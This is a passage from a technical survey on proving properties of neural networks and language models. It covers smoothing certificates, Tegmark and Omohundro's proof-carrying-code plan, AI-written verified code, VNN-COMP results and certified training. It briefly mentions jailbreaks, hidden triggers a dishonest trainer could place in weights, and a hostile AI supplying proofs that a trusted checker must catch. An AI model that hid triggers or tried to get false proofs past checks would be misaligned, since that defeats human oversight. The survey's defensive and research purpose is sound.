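Other statistical certificates have similar conditions. *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* (2026) covers language models that judge other models' responses. The prompt distribution may include jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's safety training), but the certificate holds only for one combination of generating model, sampling settings, system prompt and prompt distribution. Changing any of these requires a new calculation. *Noisy but Valid* (2026), which uses imperfect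 automatic judges to certify models, warns against relying too much on statistical certificates in high-stakes settings without other safeguards.

### Randomised smoothing

Proofs based on randomised smoothing cover all inputs close to a given one. *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (2026) traces the main result to Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter's 2019 work on image classifiers. Their method makes many copies of an image, adds random noise to each, classifies them and returns the most common answer.

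If two images are close together, their noisy copies look much alike, so the share of copies that get a particular answer can't differ very much between them. Suppose the noise in each pixel follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ, and the most common answer has probability p, which is more than one half. The answer then stays the same for every image within a distance of

σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

where Φ⁻¹(p) is the point on a standard bell curve that has a share p of the area to its left. With σ = 0.25 and p = 0.99, the distance is about 0.58. (Distance here means the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all pixels.)

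The formula works for a network of any size because the method, like BEAVER, only runs the network. The tester has to estimate p by sampling, so the guarantee holds with high confidence instead of certainty. *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (2025) reports that this sampling requires tens to hundreds of thousands of noisy copies per input. More importantly, the guarantee applies only to the majority vote over noisy copies, not to a single run of the original network without noise.

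Text causes a further difficulty because small amounts of numerical noise can't be added to words. *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* avoids this problem by studying models that take both an image and text, and adding noise only to the image. An oracle first sorts the model's responses into classes, such as harmful and harmless. The method can then certify that the class stays the same for all images near the original, but the text of the prompt must stay fixed.

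*CluCERT* (2025) applies smoothing to the text itself and calculates how far a prompt can change from a filtered version of the original wording. This could protect against an attacker who alters a few words, but it would not cover a jailbreak written from scratch, which may share almost no words with any certified prompt.

### Turning the model into a weighted automaton

Agarwal and colleagues want guarantees that are not tied to individual prompts, and propose approximating the transformer with a weighted automaton, a machine with a fixed number of states that reads a text token by token. Each move between states has a weight that depends on the token. The value of a text is found by multiplying the weights along each possible path through the states and adding up the results. Researchers have long had algorithms for comparing such automata and checking their properties, so a good approximation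 would let them use these algorithms on language models.

The conversion starts with a single attention layer. Because attention produces a weighted average, a program can update the result after each token, as long as it also stores the total weight so far. Agarwal and colleagues use this to rewrite the layer as a recurrent network, which processes one token at a time and carries a summary forward. Their printed construction divides by the total weight twice, but removing the second division fixes it. The attention weights also depend on the last token of the text, so unless that token is given in advance, the network would have to keep a separate average for every token in the vocabulary.

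The next step is to fill a large table with one row for each possible beginning of a text and one column for each possible ending. Each entry is the recurrent network's output on the combined text. If a small number of patterns can reproduce all the rows, an automaton with that number of states can reproduce the network on texts up to the chosen length. Otherwise the automaton only approximates the network, with an error that depends on how much the patterns leave out.

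The table is far too large to be practical for real vocabularies. With a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens and beginnings of at most two tokens, it has about 22.5 billion rows and as many columns. Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge that the resources required grow exponentially with length, and they haven't tried the method on a real transformer.

They also propose a statistical test for whether a model's outputs follow nearly the same distribution as a known automaton. The test needs only samples from the model, so it could be used on a proprietary system. But for texts of up to two tokens and a tolerance of 0.01, by their formula, it would need roughly a billion samples. The test is also meant to accept every model within the tolerance and reject every model beyond it, which no fixed number of samples can guarantee for models very close to the tolerance. A workable version would need a gap between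 the differences it must accept and those it must reject.

A model that passes the test could still occasionally produce harmful text. The test measures distance by adding up the differences in probability over all texts, so a model within 0.01 of a harmless automaton could produce harmful text up to 0.5% of the time.

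## The view that trained weights should be replaced by something easier to verify

People need a proof about trained weights only if they are going to use the network itself. In *Provably safe systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) proposed using ordinary code instead. In their plan, a neural network learns a task, an AI system turns what the network has learned into code, and a person or an AI proves that the code meets a specification before it is used. They agree with the sceptics that the inner workings of language models look too messy to verify easily, so they expect that the powerful systems people deploy under their plan will generally not be neural networks.

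The plan relies on neural networks being better than ordinary code for learning algorithms, but not for running them. Training can improve a network in small steps because its output changes smoothly with its weights. Python programs don't improve this way, and there are far too many possible programs to search through. But Tegmark and Omohundro argue that once a network has learned a good algorithm, ordinary code can run it just as efficiently.

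Proponents describe two ways to replace trained weights with code that is easier to verify. The trained AI system can write down what it has learned as a program, much as a physicist writes down a formula for how objects fall. Or a second AI system can read the first one's weights and work out the algorithm, which would require automating mechanistic interpretability. People would remain responsible for the specification. The result would be proof-carrying code, which is software that comes with a proof that it meets its specification. In the full plan, powerful hardware would run only such code.

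Mistakes in the extraction are less dangerous than they might seem, because the proof covers the extracted code, which is also the code that runs. Nobody has to show that it matches the network. If the extraction misses something, the program either can't be proved to meet its specification or does the job worse than the network did. A hidden trigger in the weights matters only if it gets into the code and the specification doesn't rule it out.

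### Why an untrusted AI can supply the proof

Finding a proof is usually much harder than checking one. Someone looking for the factors of 2,021 may have to try 14 prime numbers, but checking that 43 × 47 = 2,021 takes only one multiplication.

A formal proof is a list of steps, each of which must follow from earlier ones by one of a few fixed rules. The checker tests each step against those rules, regardless of why the proof works or who wrote it. Tegmark and Omohundro's example is Metamath, a proof system whose checker is only 300 lines of Python and runs in time proportional to the length of the proof. Even a hostile superintelligence could not get a false theorem past a correct checker. It could only withhold the proof or prove something other than what people wanted, so under the plan AI may write the code and the proof but never the checker.

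Finding the proof means searching through candidates, and their number grows exponentially with the proof's length. If each step offered two choices, a 40-step proof would have about a trillion candidates, while two separate 20-step proofs would have only about two million between them. Tegmark and Omohundro therefore expect AI systems to get much better at finding proofs by dividing them into smaller goals, as good programmers already do in their heads.

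Tegmark and Omohundro use a theorem of Kurt Gödel's to argue that if a safety property of a finite computer has no proof, there must be some way to violate it. But as with trained weights, the shortest proof might be far too long to use, so the extracted code needs enough structure to allow a short one.

The 300-line checker also isn't typical of the tools that AI systems use most successfully. Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, uses an SMT solver to fill in most of the proof, so its users have to trust a program far larger than the checker.

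### A conjecture about what can be extracted

In the talk *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark (2025) conjectured that the share of a network's knowledge that can be extracted grows with its intelligence. He pointed out that cats can't write code, while people can turn a modest fraction of what they know into programs. A system close to superintelligence might then be very good at exporting its knowledge as provably safe code.

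This is a conjecture, and Tegmark offered no measurements to support it. Even if it is true, an AI system might need to be as capable as an AGI before it could turn all of its own knowledge into code, a worry Tegmark and Omohundro raised in 2023. Some researchers think that would be too late.

The amount of knowledge that can't be extracted could also grow even as the extractable share rises. If a network's knowledge grew tenfold while the extractable share rose from 10% to 50%, the part that nobody could extract would be more than five times as large as before.

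### From a recurrent network to a Python program

Tegmark has also worked on reading algorithms out of weights. Michaud, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Opening the AI black box*, a paper he co-wrote, built a system called MIPS that does this automatically for small recurrent networks. Such a network carries forward a summary of what it has read, called its hidden state, and updates it with each item:

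new state = f(old state, next item)

output = g(new state)

Here f and g are small feed-forward networks. MIPS first searches for a very small network that does the task with perfect accuracy on test data. It then simplifies the weights through changes that don't affect what the network computes, such as doubling one weight and halving another.

The next step turns the network into a finite-state machine, which is always in one of a limited number of states and moves between them according to a table. A hidden state could take almost any value, but in many of these networks the values fall into tight clusters. In a network that adds binary numbers, about 10,000 hidden states formed just four clusters, enough to represent two bits. In other networks the clusters lie on a regular grid. For example, if the hidden values are 1.7, 3.2, 6.2 and 7.7, each is 0.2 plus 1.5 times a whole number, so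 the network is in effect storing 1, 2, 4 and 5.

MIPS can now write f and g as tables and search for short formulas that reproduce them. For binary addition it found the following rule, shown with clearer variable names:

```
output = carry ^ c ^ d
carry = carry + c + d > 1
```

The letters c and d stand for the next digits of the two numbers, and the symbol ^ gives 1 if an odd number of the digits are 1. This is ordinary addition with carrying, which the network had learned from examples alone.

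MIPS solved 32 of 62 tasks. GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI language model of the time, solved 30 when asked to write programs from examples, and MIPS solved 13 that GPT-4 Turbo did not. Most of the tasks MIPS solved were simple operations, such as recalling the number three places back, adding up the last few numbers or tracking whether a count is odd. MIPS also recovered three simple laws of motion. It failed to extract programs for finding the largest number so far, checking whether brackets balance, and adding numbers in bases 3 to 7.

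The team had already removed tasks that the networks couldn't learn perfectly, so all 30 failures occurred during extraction. In some cases, noise put a few wrong entries in the table, so MIPS could not find a formula that fitted it. In others, such as finding the most frequent number, the network stored information in continuous quantities, so there were no separate states to find. This second problem looks serious for language models, because attention mixes values in continuously varying proportions. Michaud and colleagues call their work a modest first attempt and leave transformers and much larger networks for future work.

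For the binary adder, the team also used Dafny to prove that the extracted program adds any two binary numbers correctly, but they had to do this proof by hand.

### AI systems that write verified code

In the other route, which does not involve reading weights, a language model receives a formal specification and writes both the program and the proof. Tegmark and his collaborators call this vericoding. *A benchmark for vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, 2025) tested nine models in Dafny, Verus (an extension of Rust) and Lean. Dafny and Verus both leave much of the proof to an SMT solver, but Verus programs must also handle details such as numbers that grow too large for the machine. In Lean, a proof assistant, the model has to find more of the proof steps itself.

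The study's widely quoted success rates, 82% for Dafny, 44% for Verus and 27% for Lean, count a task as solved if at least one of the nine models solved it. The best single models did considerably worse. Most tasks were also small, with solutions typically under 100 lines. Bursuc and colleagues inspected a sample of the successes and found that about 9% of the specifications were too weak and another 15% were poor translations from another language.

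*ALGOVERI* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) made the comparison between languages fairer by using the same 77 classical algorithms, with equivalent specifications, in all three. These algorithms are harder to verify because their correctness often depends on a whole data structure. In a balanced search tree, for example, it is fairly easy to prove that one rearrangement keeps the items in order, but much harder to prove that the whole tree stays balanced after every insertion.

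| Tasks and model | Dafny | Verus | Lean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed tasks, at least one of nine models | 82.2% | 44.3% | 26.8% |
| Mixed tasks, best single model | 67.5% | 30.9% | 17.9% |
| Classical algorithms, Gemini-3 Flash | 40.3% | 24.7% | 7.8% |
| Classical algorithms, GPT-5.3 Codex | 42.9% | 11.7% | 11.7% |

The last two rows count only solutions that also passed a check by another language model. In Dafny, the verifier accepted 55.8% of Gemini-3 Flash's solutions, but some of them implemented a simpler algorithm than the one requested. Others assumed something contradictory, from which anything follows. (GPT-5.3 Codex had eight rounds to repair its answers and Gemini-3 Flash had 15, so the comparison between the models is not quite fair.)

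AI systems do much better when they only have to prove an existing program correct, and they have improved quickly at this. Bursuc and colleagues report that the best result on a set of 782 Dafny programs rose from 68% in June 2024 to 89% for a single model about a year later. *SeVerus* (2026) cites a success rate of 93.9% for Claude Opus 4.5 on 849 proof tasks from real Verus projects, at an average cost of $13.65 per task. In Lean, *FORALL-LEAN-AGENT for Auditable Reasoning in Formal Mathematics and Software Verification* (2026) reports that recent AI agents without special tools solved between 93 and 100 of 100 software-verification tasks, though the study did not run the full set of 500. The newest models would therefore probably also do much better on the classical algorithms than the table suggests.

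These gains weaken one old objection to verified software, that the proofs take too much human work. Much of the seL4 team's effort went into the kind of proof-writing that AI systems can increasingly do. But when *SeVerus* tested agents with less and less of the existing proof material, all three models became less successful and more expensive to run.

A high success rate may also be a poor guide to what the proofs establish. In *Verified but Vacuous*, Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026) reproduced another team's method for generating verified code, using Claude Opus 4.7 to write the programs. Dafny accepted 99.1% of the programs on one common set of coding tasks. However, 94.7% of the accepted programs had no "ensures" clause, which states what must be true of a program's result. Dafny had proved some facts about these programs, such as that they finish running, but not that they return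 the right answer.

Only 1.9% of the accepted programs had an "ensures" clause that referred to a definition in the separate specification. That figure may slightly undercount the programs with useful clauses, because a clause can state a useful property without such a reference, but at most 5.3% had any "ensures" clause.

Even a clause that refers to the specification can be too weak. Suppose a program should return the largest number in a list, but its specification requires only that the result is not negative. A program that always returns 0 then passes, even for the list 5, 3, 7. Vempaty and colleagues required this reference in their own method, but 11.5% of the verified programs still failed hidden tests on one set of tasks and 14.8% on another. They caution that such failures can have causes other than a weak specification.

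All of this evidence that AI systems can increasingly write verified programs comes from tasks that people know how to specify, such as sorting a list or updating a tree. It doesn't show that a language model could write down, as a program, how it translates a poem or recognises a joke.

### Networks whose weights a language model writes

In the newest variant, the system in use is still a neural network, but a language model sets its weights from a description of the task instead of training it. Researchers call this weight-space programming.

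Two ReLUs are enough to test whether a whole number x has reached a threshold c:

ReLU(x − c + 1) − ReLU(x − c)

For whole numbers x and c, ReLU(x − c + 1) − ReLU(x − c) is 1 when x is at least c and 0 otherwise. If c is 4, this gives 0 when x is 3, 1 when x is 4, and 1 when x is 7, because 4 − 3 = 1. If two such tests give the values a and b, then ReLU(a + b − 1) is 1 only when both tests succeed. A language model can combine these pieces into rules such as "if there are at least 4 units of fuel and a passenger is waiting, pick up the passenger".

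In *Spec2Weights*, Bhattacharjee, Farazi and colleagues (2026) used a language model to write 15 networks with between 127 and 194,618 weights. The model wrote short Python programs that set the weights without any training data. The team then proved 12 of the networks exact for every input in a stated set, in about a minute or less each. These networks can, for example, read Roman numerals, detect a check in chess, and tell whether a filled Sudoku grid is valid.

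One network checks the last digit of a 16-digit card number, which guards against typing errors. There are 10^16 possible inputs, but the network uses only a running total to which each digit adds between 0 and 9. The total can take only 145 values, and the proof took a tenth of a second. An ordinary trained network has no such simple quantity for a verifier to follow.

The proofs found limits that testing had missed. One network that calculates shortest paths had passed every test on maps of up to 200 points. The proof showed that it is exact for distances up to 4,096 and wrong beyond that, and the team confirmed that it fails at 4,097. Another network gave the wrong weekday for every date because the language model had reproduced one constant incorrectly. The team corrected the constant before proving the network exact.

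The team also gave Claude Opus 5.5 thirty new specifications with randomly chosen details, such as calendars with odd week lengths. Of its first attempts, 25 were proved exact. The other five calculated taxes and were within 11 cents of the right amount at every whole dollar tested. A much smaller open model, Qwen3.8-27B, met the team's standard on 23 of the 30, and on 25 when it could reason for longer and run its code.

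In *Weight-Space Programming of Policies and Their Verification via Model Checking*, Dennis Gross (2026) applied the idea to networks that choose actions, such as where a taxi drives next. Two language models wrote the weights directly for three small simulated environments. The model checker Storm then went through every situation the network could reach and calculated the network's probability of success. In all 18 runs, the network reached the best possible probability at the first attempt.

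Gross also set a safety requirement that the taxi complete two jobs without ever carrying a passenger while it has less than 4 units of fuel. All six runs ended with a network that met this requirement. In one run, the language model edited the weights to match the best action in more situations, which raised the network's score from 37.9% to 98.4% but broke the safety requirement completely. The model checker detected the failure, and one more round of editing fixed it.

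These networks had at most two hidden layers of 32 neurons, and even then the language models often wrote out the wrong number of rows of weights. Bhattacharjee and colleagues avoided that problem by having the model write a program instead, but they have not certified any transformers. They also concede that an ordinary program is simpler for anyone who needs only a standalone rule. A written network is useful mainly where hardware can run only networks, or where a larger model needs one part to be exact.

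These results leave the question about trained weights unanswered because they concern weights chosen to be easy to reason about, much as the seL4 programmers wrote C code with the proof in mind. Unconstrained training does not select weights for that property. The language models that wrote the weights were themselves trained in the ordinary way, and this work proves nothing about their own weights.

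### Can explicit software compete with learning?

Hatfield-Dodds likes the idea of using AI to write verified software, but denies that it can replace other work on AI safety. He doubts that explicit software will outperform machine learning at the things machine learning does best. He says people should use explicit software wherever it works better, but they will keep using neural networks for some tasks, and someone will still have to deal with the risks of those networks.

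Tegmark and Omohundro gave the advocates' answer in 2023. They wrote that "The black box helps for learning, not for execution", so verified software that reproduced what a network had learned should not perform worse. In his 2025 talk, Tegmark gave the example of a scientist who discovers a new algorithm for flying a rocket to the space station. He said people would ask for the code and verify it rather than put the scientist on board to steer.

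This answer works if somebody has already extracted the algorithm, but whether anyone can do that is in dispute. Anyone can trivially turn a language model into ordinary code by writing out its multiplications as a Python program with billions of constants. That program would perform as well as the network but be no easier to verify. For the plan to succeed, the network's abilities must have a description that is short and structured enough for a proof. All the programs that MIPS recovered were short, and research on compact proofs gives some reason to suspect that parts of what a trained network does have no short explanation.

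Spec2Weights compared networks written by a language model with trained networks of the same design, and the results look good for the written ones on tasks with explicit rules. On the card-number check, the trained network did no better than chance after about 10 million examples, while the written network was always right. But as Bhattacharjee and colleagues point out, the language model was given the rule and the trained network had to learn it from examples. Machine learning is most valuable where nobody can state the rule, so this comparison doesn't answer Hatfield-Dodds's objection.

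He also argues that a world with only verified tools would not remain free of agents, because anyone could turn a capable tool into an agent with a simple loop of asking it which action would be best and carrying out the answer. Tegmark and Omohundro would prevent this with hardware that runs only code with a proof of safety. That would work only if every provider of powerful hardware took part and the specifications covered the actions the tool recommends, including their effects in the physical world.

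The plan has more modest uses that do not depend on any of this. Tegmark's collaborators are trying to verify the messaging app Signal, and Tegmark and Omohundro list secure computers and infrastructure among the first things to build. Verified software of this kind would make it harder for an AI system to break into other machines, even if nobody can prove anything about the system's weights.

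## How large a network can be verified today

The best evidence on how large a trained network can be and still be verified comes from VNN-COMP, the yearly competition for neural network verifiers. In the main part of the 2026 round, Ladner and colleagues ran 13 tools on 3,373 problems. The winner, α,β-CROWN, proved every property it was given about a network with 138 million parameters, but left more than a third of the properties unproven for two much smaller networks, each with fewer than 80,000 parameters.

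### How the competition works

Each problem, called an instance, consists of a network, a specification and a timeout. In a typical instance, a tool has 100 seconds to prove that the network is locally robust around one image or find a counterexample. A benchmark is a set of related instances whose timeouts should total no more than six hours, though two benchmarks exceeded this in 2026. All tools run on rented machines of equal cost, and most teams chose a machine with a single 24 GB GPU.

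A tool earns 10 points for a correct proof or a valid counterexample, and nothing if it runs out of time or stops without an answer. It loses 150 points for a wrong answer. The organisers then scale the scores on each benchmark so that the best tool gets 100, which makes a benchmark with 18 instances count as much as one with 1,080.

α,β-CROWN settled 3,164 of the 3,373 instances, or 94%, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. The counterexamples are weak evidence about scale, because a tool only has to find one bad input and run the network on it.

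### Who chooses the problems

The 94% figure is weak evidence about problems outside the competition. Whoever proposes a benchmark picks its networks, specifications and timeouts, and has little reason to propose problems that no tool can solve. A benchmark gets into the main part only if at least half of the participating teams vote for it. The α,β-CROWN team proposed or helped propose seven of the 24 benchmarks in that part.

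Proposers also adjust their benchmarks, which can make them harder or easier. For two sets of image classifiers, the α,β-CROWN team removed the instances that plain CROWN could already prove. For an object detector, the team replaced most of the network with a much smaller one to make verification simpler.

One benchmark, safeNLP, supplies nearly a third of all the instances and more than half of α,β-CROWN's counterexamples. Its two networks have only about 4,000 parameters each. One recognises when a user is asking whether a chatbot is human, and the other recognises medical questions. These are realistic safety tasks, but a separate language model first turns each sentence into a list of numbers, and the verifier does not examine that model. The verifier proves that the small network gives the right answer for every list of 30 numbers within certain ranges. The proposers chose these ranges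 to include a set of rewordings of one sentence, so a new rewording may fall outside them.

Many of the instances are also easy by current standards. Konstantin Kaulen, one of the organisers, entered a deliberately minimal tool called SuperSimple, which searches for a counterexample and then tries bound propagation without splitting into cases. It settled 1,551 instances (46% of the total), just over half of them from safeNLP.

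### Large networks with easy questions, small networks with hard ones

Individual benchmarks are more informative than the total. The table shows α,β-CROWN's results on five of them.

| Benchmark | Parameters per network | Input values | Instances | Proved | Refuted | Unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu (collision avoidance) | 13,000 | 5 | 186 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Image generators | 500,000 to 68 million | 5 | 21 | 8 | 12 | 1 |
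| VGGNet16 (image classifier) | 138 million | 150,528 | 18 | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 | 200 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Traffic signs | 0.9 to 1.8 million | 2,700 to 12,288 | 45 | 0 | 36 | 9 |

ACAS Xu consists of the 45 aircraft networks on which Katz and colleagues tested Reluplex. Each network has 300 neurons and five inputs that describe the positions and movements of two aircraft. The competition checks four properties on all 45 networks and six more on one network each, for 186 instances in total. Verification originally took between seconds and days, and some instances never finished. In 2026 three tools settled all 186 with a limit of 116 seconds per instance, and α,β-CROWN took about two seconds on many of them.

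VGGNet16, which sorts photographs into categories, has more than 10,000 times as many parameters. The 18 properties to be proved cover changes ranging from a single pixel to all 150,528 colour values. α,β-CROWN proved all 18, vibecheck proved 16, and two other tools proved 15 each. This is a real achievement, but 18 properties is a small sample, and the time limit averaged 20 minutes.

Each image generator receives a distance and four numbers that control the surroundings, and draws a road scene with a vehicle at that distance. A second network, joined to the generator, estimates the distance from the picture. The property to verify is that the estimate stays close to the requested distance. Some of these combined networks are close to VGGNet16 in order of magnitude, and some contain transformer layers, but a verifier has to consider only small ranges of the five input numbers. α,β-CROWN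 proved or disproved the property in 20 of the 21 instances, although more of the properties were false than true.

The vision transformers are classifiers that use attention on small images, and the specification lets each colour value change by up to 1/255. The proposers kept the networks small, with two or three layers and three attention heads. They also replaced layer normalisation with batch normalisation, which uses fixed numbers after training, so the verifier does not have to bound a division by an uncertain value. Even so, α,β-CROWN proved only 123 of the 200 properties. The other 77 make up more than a third of all the instances it did not settle in the main part of the competition.

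(The official results list proofs of all 200 properties for another tool, ACT. No other tool got past 123, and the proposers warn that the benchmark may not expose unsound verifiers, because they had removed most of the instances with counterexamples. It would be rash to treat the 200 as established.)

The comparison is a little unfair to the vision transformers because their proposers removed the easy instances. CIFAR-100, a benchmark of ordinary image classifiers, allows a fairer comparison because the α,β-CROWN team removed its easy instances too. It has the same input size and 100-second timeout, but its networks have 2.5 to 3.8 million parameters, more than 30 times as many as the vision transformers. α,β-CROWN proved 127 of its 200 properties and refuted 33, leaving 40 unsettled, compared with 77 for the vision transformers. The two sets of networks were also trained differently, which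 may explain some of the gap.

### What makes an instance hard

The size of the input set matters because it determines which neurons are unstable. Suppose a neuron in the first layer multiplies each input value by 0.01 or −0.01, and its input for the original image is 0.5. If all 3,072 values can change by 1/255, the neuron's input can move by at most

3,072 × 0.01 × 1/255 ≈ 0.12

so it stays positive and the neuron is stable. If the values can change by 8/255, the input can move by about 0.96 and the neuron may switch off. If only the three colour values of one pixel can change by 1/255, the input moves by about 0.0001, so nearly every neuron in the first layer is stable.

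This helps to explain how a tool can prove something about a network with 138 million parameters. It also explains why α,β-CROWN did well on MetaRoom, a benchmark about cameras on indoor robots, where it settled 99 of the 100 instances on networks with up to 7.4 million parameters. Some of the MetaRoom specifications cover camera movements of only about a hundredth of a millimetre.

If a network has few inputs, a verifier can divide the input ranges instead of splitting on neurons. Halving the range of each of the five ACAS Xu inputs gives 32 smaller problems, and interval and linear bounds are usually much tighter on each one. Doing the same for a small image with 3,072 inputs would give about 10^925 problems. This is why tools can verify large networks that have few inputs, and can sometimes prove properties over their entire input range.

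The networks in the cersyve benchmark certify that a controller keeps a machine within safe limits. The property must be proved for every state the specification allows, not only near a few examples. α,β-CROWN settled all 12 instances. The competition's broadest guarantees apply to these networks, which are among its smallest, with two to six inputs and at most about 4,000 parameters.

The number of unstable neurons matters even if the network's function stays the same. A benchmark called ReluSplitter takes existing instances and rewrites their networks so that stable neurons become unstable. The principle is easy to see with a neuron whose input z always lies between 2 and 4. Its output is simply z, but the same output can also be written as

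ReLU(z − 3) − ReLU(3 − z) + 3

which uses two unstable neurons. A person can see that this equals z, but a verifier that bounds the two ReLUs separately may have to split into cases to discover it. α,β-CROWN and vibecheck settled all 120 instances in this benchmark, while NeuralSAT, which came fourth overall, settled 108.

Parameter count is a poor guide to whether a network can be verified. One benchmark of networks with a special lattice structure includes some with as many as 67 million parameters, yet five tools settled all 32 instances. The networks have only two inputs, and many of their weights are zero.

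Verifiers can handle even networks built to encode logical formulas when the networks are small. One benchmark turns 100 random 3-SAT formulas into networks, much as Katz and colleagues did in their hardness proof. The formulas have up to 100 variables and 500 clauses, and α,β-CROWN solved all of them within the time limit.

The type of layer also matters. The traffic-sign networks use a sign function, which outputs −1 or 1, so a tiny change in a neuron's input can make its output jump. No tool proved any of the 45 properties, mostly because these networks make mistakes easily. α,β-CROWN found counterexamples to 36 of the properties, and the specifications allowed some fairly large changes to the images. The vision transformers are better evidence that some layers are hard to bound, because the proposers had searched their instances thoroughly for counterexamples and found none.

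### What has grown since earlier competitions

The competition has grown quickly. Kaulen and colleagues report that eight teams entered in 2025, one of which withdrew, and that the main part had 16 benchmarks. A year later there were 13 tools and 24 benchmarks. VGGNet16 moved from the extended part to the main part, which means at least half of the teams now wanted to be scored on it.

The tools have improved too. Bak's nnenum won the first competition in 2020 but came eleventh in 2026, even though its developers had continued to work on it. However, it lost points by entering only about half of the benchmarks. The progress on ACAS Xu is clearer, because the networks and properties are the same ones that used to take up to several days to verify.

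Bounds for attention are also improving. In *Parameterized Abstract Interpretation for Transformer Verification*, Huang, Wei and colleagues propose two families of adjustable linear bounds for the products inside attention. They claim that these bounds verify many instances that existing methods cannot.

The competition's specification language has also changed. Its new version, VNN-LIB 2.0, lets a property refer to several networks, or to several runs of the same one. In the old version, stating that increasing a certain input never lowers the output, for example, required changing the network. The new ability could matter for language models, which run many times to produce a response, but the benchmarks that use it so far concern much simpler systems.

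The largest network is still VGGNet16, from the 2022 competition, with 138 million parameters. The vision transformers date from 2023. To make the CIFAR-100 benchmark easier, its proposers kept only the two medium-sized networks of the four used in 2022. Meanwhile, language models with many billions of parameters became ordinary products. The best verifiers can now settle far more questions about networks of roughly the same size, but the gap between those networks and the largest ones in use has widened.

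### Networks with a billion parameters

Memory is one practical limit, because the standard tools keep both a network's weights and the numbers that describe its linear bounds on a single GPU. In *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026) spread this memory load over two GPUs using methods from the training of large models.

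One test ran CROWN on a network with about a billion weights, nearly all of them between 4,096 inputs and a single layer of 262,144 neurons. A batch of 2,048 inputs took about 27 GB of memory on one GPU, or half as much on each of two. The test was reported only as a measure of memory use, so it shows that a verifier can compute bounds for a network of this size, but not that the bounds are tight enough to prove anything. The network also has only one hidden layer, so it avoids the errors that build up in deeper networks.

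The method in that test saves memory by dividing the calculation, which makes the bounds looser for deeper networks. In a six-layer network, some bounds moved by more than 700. Another method divides only the stored weights and reassembles each layer just before the verifier uses it. It gives the same bounds as a single GPU and reduced peak memory by 34 to 39% on wide networks. Vorobyov and Ilyushin also used it to complete a proof for the larger of the two CIFAR-100 networks.

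During branch and bound, however, the adjustable slopes that the verifier stores for individual neurons took up more memory than the weights. More GPUs would help with storage, but they wouldn't reduce the number of cases.

The largest transformers with published proofs over a set of inputs seem to be versions of GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) reports sound certificates for the version with 124 million parameters and for the larger GPT-2 medium. Both are much larger than the vision transformers in the competition. But the certificates apply only to individual attention heads in the first two layers of the smaller model and the second layer of the larger one. They cover very small numerical changes to a few sample texts, and they do not bound the model's final output.

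No sound proof over a set of inputs appears to exist for a transformer with a billion parameters or more. In 2026, the developers of NeuralSAT published a paper on ZonoGPT, a method meant for large GPT models, but the paper's title presents the work as a step "towards" verifying them. BEAVER has produced proofs about models with up to 70 billion parameters, but each proof covers a single prompt. *Veriphi* (2026), which verifies classifiers over ranges of inputs, also treats BEAVER's checks on generated text as a different kind of problem.

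A language model with 10 billion parameters is about 70 times as large as VGGNet16 and more than 130,000 times as large as the vision transformers. The best confirmed result for the vision transformers was 123 proofs out of 200, and each proof covered only barely visible changes to one small picture. A useful safety property for a chatbot would have to cover prompts that differ in every word.

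## Whether it matters how the weights were trained

Many of the networks in the competition were trained with robustness or verification in mind. The α,β-CROWN team used CROWN's bounds while training the CIFAR-100 networks. The team that proposed safeNLP trained its networks to withstand attacks inside the same kind of region that the verifiers later had to check. Ladner and colleagues disclose these choices, but the competition's success rates may be too optimistic for networks trained without verification in mind.

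How the weights were trained doesn't affect whether a proof about them is valid. The proof refers only to the numbers in the weight file and the rules for calculating with them, so people can trust it without trusting whoever trained the model. But it covers only that file. Any further training changes the weights, and verification then has to start again, much as the seL4 team had to repair its proof after changes to the kernel. Developers often update language models, so a proof that takes months to compute could be out of date before it is finished.

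Training affects whether the weights have a given property and how hard that is to prove. It also lets a dishonest trainer hide something in the weights.

### Training on attacks and training on bounds

Ordinary training often produces image classifiers that a tiny, carefully chosen change to the image can fool. Local robustness is then false for many images, so no verifier can prove it for them.

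Adversarial training deals with this by attacking the network as it learns. At each step, a program searches for a small change to a training image that increases the loss, which is a numerical measure of the network's error. The training procedure then adjusts the weights to reduce the loss on the changed image. Certified training uses bound propagation instead of an attack. It calculates limits on the output scores for every allowed change, works out the loss for the worst scores within those limits, and adjusts the weights to reduce that. For any image,

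loss under attack ≤ true worst-case loss ≤ loss from the bounds

Adversarial training lowers the loss under a particular attack, but a better attack might still find inputs with a higher loss. Certified training instead lowers a loss computed from bounds on the network's outputs, and the true worst-case loss can't exceed this computed loss.

Suppose the correct label leads its closest rival by 2 on the original image, but the bounds guarantee only that the lead stays above −1 when the image changes. Ordinary training uses the lead of 2, which is already comfortable. Certified training uses the lower limit of −1 instead and keeps adjusting the weights until that limit rises above zero, which proves that this rival cannot win.

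Training can tighten the bounds by making neurons stable. For example, a neuron might compute 3x₁ − 3x₂ + 0.1, where x₁ and x₂ are equal in the original image and each can change by up to 0.1. The result lies between −0.5 and 0.7, so the neuron is unstable. If training changes the formula to x₁ − x₂ + 0.5, the result lies between 0.3 and 0.7, and the neuron is stable.

### True but expensive to prove

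Koller, Ladner and Althoff (2024), in *Set-Based Training for Neural Network Verification*, compared four training methods on image classifiers with six layers. TRADES is a form of adversarial training. Interval bound propagation (IBP) trains on interval bounds. SABR also uses intervals, but over a smaller range of changes, so that the bounds exaggerate less during training. The team's own set-based method uses zonotopes and minimises

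(1 − τ) × loss at the centre + (τ/ε) × size of the output zonotope

where ε is the allowed change and τ sets how much the size counts.

The table shows average results on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories, when each colour value can change by up to 2/255. The last column counts only images that a single zonotope calculation could verify, without splitting into cases.

| Training method | Correct on original images | Still correct under attack | Proved in one pass |
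|---|---|---|---|
| TRADES | 83.0% | 67.4% | 0% |
| IBP | 46.5% | 42.1% | 36.8% |
| SABR | 54.2% | 48.0% | 40.0% |
| Set-based | 63.9% | 55.2% | 37.8% |

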